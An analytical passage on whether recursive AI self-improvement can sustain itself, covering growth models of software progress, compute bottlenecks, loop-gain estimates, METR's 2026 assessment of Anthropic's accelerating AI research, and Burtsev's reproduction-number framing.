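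Periodic Labs, an American company that raised $300 million in 2025, is building automated laboratories to try to get feedback from physical experiments. AI systems propose new materials, and robots make and test them. The result of an experiment is as objective as the result of a chess game, but it takes far longer to get. AlphaZero, by comparison, played 44 million games of chess in nine hours.

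## Whether each improvement pays for the next

AlphaZero-style programs got steadily better at Hex, but each equal gain in skill took ten times as much computation as the last. A program that improved its own design might do better, because a more capable designer could find the next improvement with less work. But the remaining improvements tend to be harder to find. The conjecture's fourth premise is that the designer's progress makes up for this growing difficulty. Philosophers and AI theorists first stated the premise, economists expressed it in equations, and in 2026 researchers tried to measure the feedback inside an AI company.

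### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Good's argument left open how much better each machine would be than its designer. Chalmers addressed this in 2010 with his *proportionality thesis*. In a later wording that Yudkowsky quotes, an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. For example, if an AI that scores 100 on some scale can design one that scores 105, then an AI that scores 105 can design one that scores 110, so each 5-point gain leads to another and the loop gain is exactly 1.

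Whether the thesis is true depends on how intelligence is measured, and nobody has found a natural scale for it. The same series of AIs would improve by growing steps on a scale that spreads out the highest scores and by shrinking steps on one that squeezes them together. The thesis remains vague until someone ties the scale to something countable, such as the amount of research an AI does in a year.

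Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* compares self-improvement to an atomic pile, as Turing did, but uses figures from a real one. In December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 neutrons in the next round, and the total doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without them, each neutron would have led to only 0.9946 in the next round, and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second.

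Two loops with the same gain can run at very different speeds. An AI that can improve its software overnight would benefit much sooner than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

In one of three positions Yudkowsky outlined, the gain is below 1 and the result is an "intelligence fizzle". The argument for this position is that most hard problems need exponentially more computation for each equal increase in performance. If *w* units of thought produce an improvement of log *w*, a million units produce about 13.8, and adding that 13.8 to the original million barely changes the next improvement.

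A gain slightly above 1 gives an "intelligence combustion", in which AI speeds up economic growth gradually. The world economy has grown this way for decades, roughly exponentially, as people reinvest their discoveries. Yudkowsky associated this view with Hanson.

Yudkowsky argued for a gain well above 1 partly because evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also repeated his earlier point that culture had advanced without any redesign of the brain. He called the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". It suggests that better brains did not become dramatically harder to find, but it can't show how much a better brain helps to design the next one, because natural selection produced those brains. He proposed that each side write down its expected curve of returns so that others could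 check it against history.

### A model of growth

Bostrom's ratio of optimisation power (effort) to recalcitrance (difficulty) gives the general shape of such a curve, but using it requires specifying how quickly each grows.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *S* be the level of AI software, so that doubling *S* halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. Let *R* be the research effort. In suitable units, the proportional growth rate of *S* is

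*R*^λ × *S*^(−β).

The first factor represents Bostrom's optimisation power. Its exponent λ (lambda) is usually less than 1, because twice as many researchers don't make twice as many discoveries. If λ is 0.6, doubling the research effort raises the growth rate by about 52%. The second factor represents recalcitrance. Its exponent β (beta) measures how quickly discoveries get harder as the software improves. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *S* cuts the growth rate by about 29%.

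Now suppose AI does all the research and research effort rises in proportion to *S*. The growth rate becomes *S*^(λ−β), so it rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. With β at 0.5, three cases give these results, where the unit of time is however long the first doubling takes:

| Research effort | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
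|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human staff | 41% longer | 75 | 2,470 |
| AI, λ = 0.4 | 7% longer | 14 | 42 |
| AI, λ = 0.6 | 7% shorter | 7.5 | 11 |

In the last case, the doubling times add up to only about 15 units, after which the equation gives infinitely good software. As with Solomonoff's equations, the model therefore stops being realistic before then.

In the middle case, every doubling takes longer than the one before, so growth is not a runaway. But the software still becomes about a thousand times as efficient in 14 units of time, while a fixed staff would need 75. Growth in this model never stops, even when the loop is too weak to sustain its pace. A self-improving program could therefore improve a great deal without satisfying the fourth premise.

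The two AI cases would also be hard to tell apart early on. By the third doubling, one loop is 13% faster than it was at the start and the other takes 15% longer. A few lucky discoveries or a larger computer could easily hide the difference.

### When computation or experiments are scarce

The table assumes that better software increases every part of the research effort. But AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which requires chips, and better software doesn't increase the supply of chips. OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computation in 2024 for final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

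If researchers and experiments contribute equally, *R* is the square root of their product. With the computation for experiments fixed, research effort then grows only with the square root of *S*. The exponent in the growth rate falls from 0.1 (0.6 − 0.5) to −0.2 (0.3 − 0.5), so each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. Progress slows down even though the AI is as good at research as before, and it would speed up again only if λ exceeded 1.

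The outcome depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. If it can't, a million brilliant AI researchers will mostly wait for results, and progress will be little faster than with a fixed staff. Scarce chips matter much less if careful reasoning can identify the few experiments worth running. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to estimate this from companies' spending was inconclusive. Better software also eases the chip shortage by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, except when an experiment is informative only at the scale of the best current models.

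A shortage of computation for the final training run could have a similar effect. MIT FutureTech found that most of the gains of the past decade came from methods that save more on larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a new algorithm is useful only once computers reach a certain size. Even if an AI invented many such algorithms, its successors would gain nothing from them until someone built bigger computers. But researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they expected to have large computers. An AI that was short of chips would have much more reason than they did to look for algorithms that make the best use of a fixed number of chips.

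AI may also be good at only some parts of the work, which would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half the computation. If AI makes the first step need almost no computation but can't improve the second, the total falls by about half and then stays there. Improvement also stops when a step reaches a natural ceiling. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. An evaluator that looked only at the first few rounds would see rapid self-improvement in both examples.

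Money can loosen some of these limits. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. In Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model, these economic loops add to the software loop, so the total can exceed the threshold even if the software loop can't reach it alone. Like the late neutrons in Fermi's pile, the economic loops act slowly, because building data centres takes much longer than changing code.

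### How strong the loop is

To estimate the strength of the software loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

1. *The return on research effort.* Software efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year, so they set this return at 1.
2. *The effect of software on ability.* They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling the efficiency of the software adds about 7 points.
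3. *The effect of ability on research effort.* This is how much more research a company gets done for each extra point. There is almost no direct evidence about it.

For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points have to triple research effort, which can then triple the software's efficiency again. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%.

The calculation avoids the difficulty with Chalmers's thesis because the scale of ability cancels out. On an index with twice as many points, each point would add less to research. The calculation also shows why the fizzle argument isn't decisive. Although the index rises only with the logarithm of computation, a few points could sustain the loop if they made researchers productive enough.

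Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual effect. The best score among the Claude models in their comparison rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported being about four times as productive with AI. Even if that were accurate, productivity would have risen by only 9% per point. At that rate, tripling software efficiency would less than double research effort, for a loop gain of about 0.56. The paper concludes that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be getting stronger.

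The fourfold figure is doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a full fourfold speed-up would mean the company gets as much from its AI as it would from having its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including thinking, writing and meetings. The post calls this very unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues also think the figure is probably too high, and point out that even a real speed-up in human work raises total research by less, because experiments also need computation.

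Other evidence suggests the effect is still substantial. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argues that under standard economic models, this increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026). He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

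The technologist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, which puts its current gain at 0.1 to 0.2. Combined with Cunningham and colleagues' other figures, that gain would mean those 16 points made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. Naam expects AI to keep improving very quickly by the standards of other technologies, but thinks that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

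The two estimates differ mainly because nobody outside the companies knows how much AI adds to research. Both estimates are also averages, and the effect has not been constant. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could stay well below 15% even if the latest points were worth more than 15%.

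### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR obtained much better data when Anthropic gave it access to the company's internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its report on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the report's summary and lists what METR could see, including test scores for unreleased models, records of software efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, surveys, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff.

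The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

Much of the evidence for this comes from models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an earlier estimate, published with Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Anyone tracking only released models could easily have missed part of the change.

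METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from Anthropic increasing its training computation faster than before. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but considered that figure very uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff said that AI was still contributing more by assisting them than by working fully independently.

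The staff's own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, those who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Cunningham and colleagues' model, doubling research effort would be enough for a self-sustaining loop if the newer AI model scored less than about 4.5 points higher. But METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

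METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress in messier work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later rate look better. But METR may have underestimated the acceleration if growth has risen further in recent months or if AI soon takes over more of the research.

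METR also looked for shortages that could weaken the loop. It found no sign that a lack of algorithms, data or computation for training or experiments would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. This finding is the most relevant to the fourth premise, but METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it had little confidence in its final view.

Outsiders can't check this finding because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster.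 He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. The assessment is therefore the best evidence available on the speed of progress inside a leading AI company, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

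### Faster progress and self-sustaining progress

METR's finding that progress has doubled is compatible with the finding that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue without any growth in staff, computation or other outside inputs. Anthropic was adding people and chips throughout, so the measured pace doesn't show what the loop could do by itself.

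Suppose growth in staff and chips would produce one unit of progress a year without help from AI. With a loop gain of 0.5, progress would settle at two units a year. The loop doubles the pace, but the faster pace still depends on the outside growth, so progress would slow again if the company stopped hiring and buying chips.

The same arithmetic allows a rough comparison of the estimates. A gain of 0.56, which the engineers' fourfold estimate implies, would eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast. Under Naam's estimate, progress would become only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. If METR is right about both the acceleration and AI's share of it, AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.6, which corresponds to a gain of nearly 0.4. That is well below 1, but about two to four times the gain in Naam's estimate.

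This comparison assumes that the pace has settled, and it probably hasn't. A loop with a gain above 1 would also reach a doubled pace while still accelerating, so the calculation could underestimate the gain. It could also overestimate it, because a company can speed up by using AI more, as well as by using better AI, and some of the benefit of using it more comes only once. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation spent on running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

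Progress can also accelerate for reasons unrelated to self-improvement. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four measures it examined. The best explanation seemed to be the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores jumped suddenly when these models arrived, and the models then improved about two to three times as fast as others. A new method like this can speed up progress even if people discover it without help from AI.

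Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. Mikhail Burtsev defines a *reproduction number*, similar to the one for infectious diseases, as

χ*a*/σ.

Here *a* is how much a more capable AI could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and the rest of the development process, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. As with the loop gain, the threshold for *a*χ/σ is 1. Suppose *a* is 0.8 and σ is 0.5. If half of the benefit survives, *a*χ/σ is 0.8. If a company streamlines its reviews so that three-quarters survives, it rises to 1.2, although the AI is no more capable than before.

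Such a change might go unnoticed for years. In Burtsev's model, the time needed to build each successor limits how fast an improvement's effect can grow, however much research a company does. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and six months between successors, the effect takes at least 3.6 years to double. With a reproduction number of 2, it could double every six months.

Self-improvement may also sustain itself across several companies even if it can't within any one of them. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads, on average, to 0.6 further improvements there and 0.5 at the other. Neither company could sustain the process alone, but across both, each improvement would lead to 1.1 more, which is enough to keep it going. METR's assessment of Anthropic could not rule this out, because AI companies use one another's published ideas and hire one another's staff.

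Burtsev also shows that a loop can amplify itself for a while and then stop. If a method has a limit, σ rises without bound as the system approaches it, and the reproduction number eventually falls below 1. A new method could raise the limit and start the loop again. Demonstrating a gain above 1 today would therefore leave open whether self-improvement can continue without a foreseeable stop.

### What company measurements imply for a small seed

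Anthropic's loop began with large trained models, a large codebase, a skilled staff and data centres full of chips. New information came from experiments, tests and people. The improver got better because the company used newer models to help build their successors. METR's findings therefore support the third premise and give some evidence about the fourth, but almost none about whether a short program would be enough to start such a loop.

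The figures also don't apply to a small seed, because the strength of the loop depends on how capable the AI already is. GPT-1 could do almost nothing for AI research, so a program at its level that relied on its own research would have had a loop gain near zero. Language models became useful researchers only after people had spent years improving them and trained them on vast amounts of text. This fits Yudkowsky's 2002 view that a system needs considerable intelligence before it can usefully redesign itself.

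A small seed could avoid this problem by first becoming capable through ordinary learning, with a fixed learning rule, and redesigning itself only later. AlphaZero became superhuman at Go without redesigning its learning rule, and Byrnes expects a brain-like algorithm to do the same across most fields. The fourth premise would then matter only after the seed had gained most of its capability.

An isolated program would also lack the outside growth that helps a company. If its gain were 0.5 and its hardware stayed the same, its progress would slow, whereas a company with the same gain would double its pace. The program might still improve a great deal, as the case with λ = 0.4 shows, provided the difficulty rose no faster than in the model. To test this, someone would have to hold the program's hardware, data and human help fixed, let it improve itself several times, and measure whether each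 doubling took more or less time than the last.
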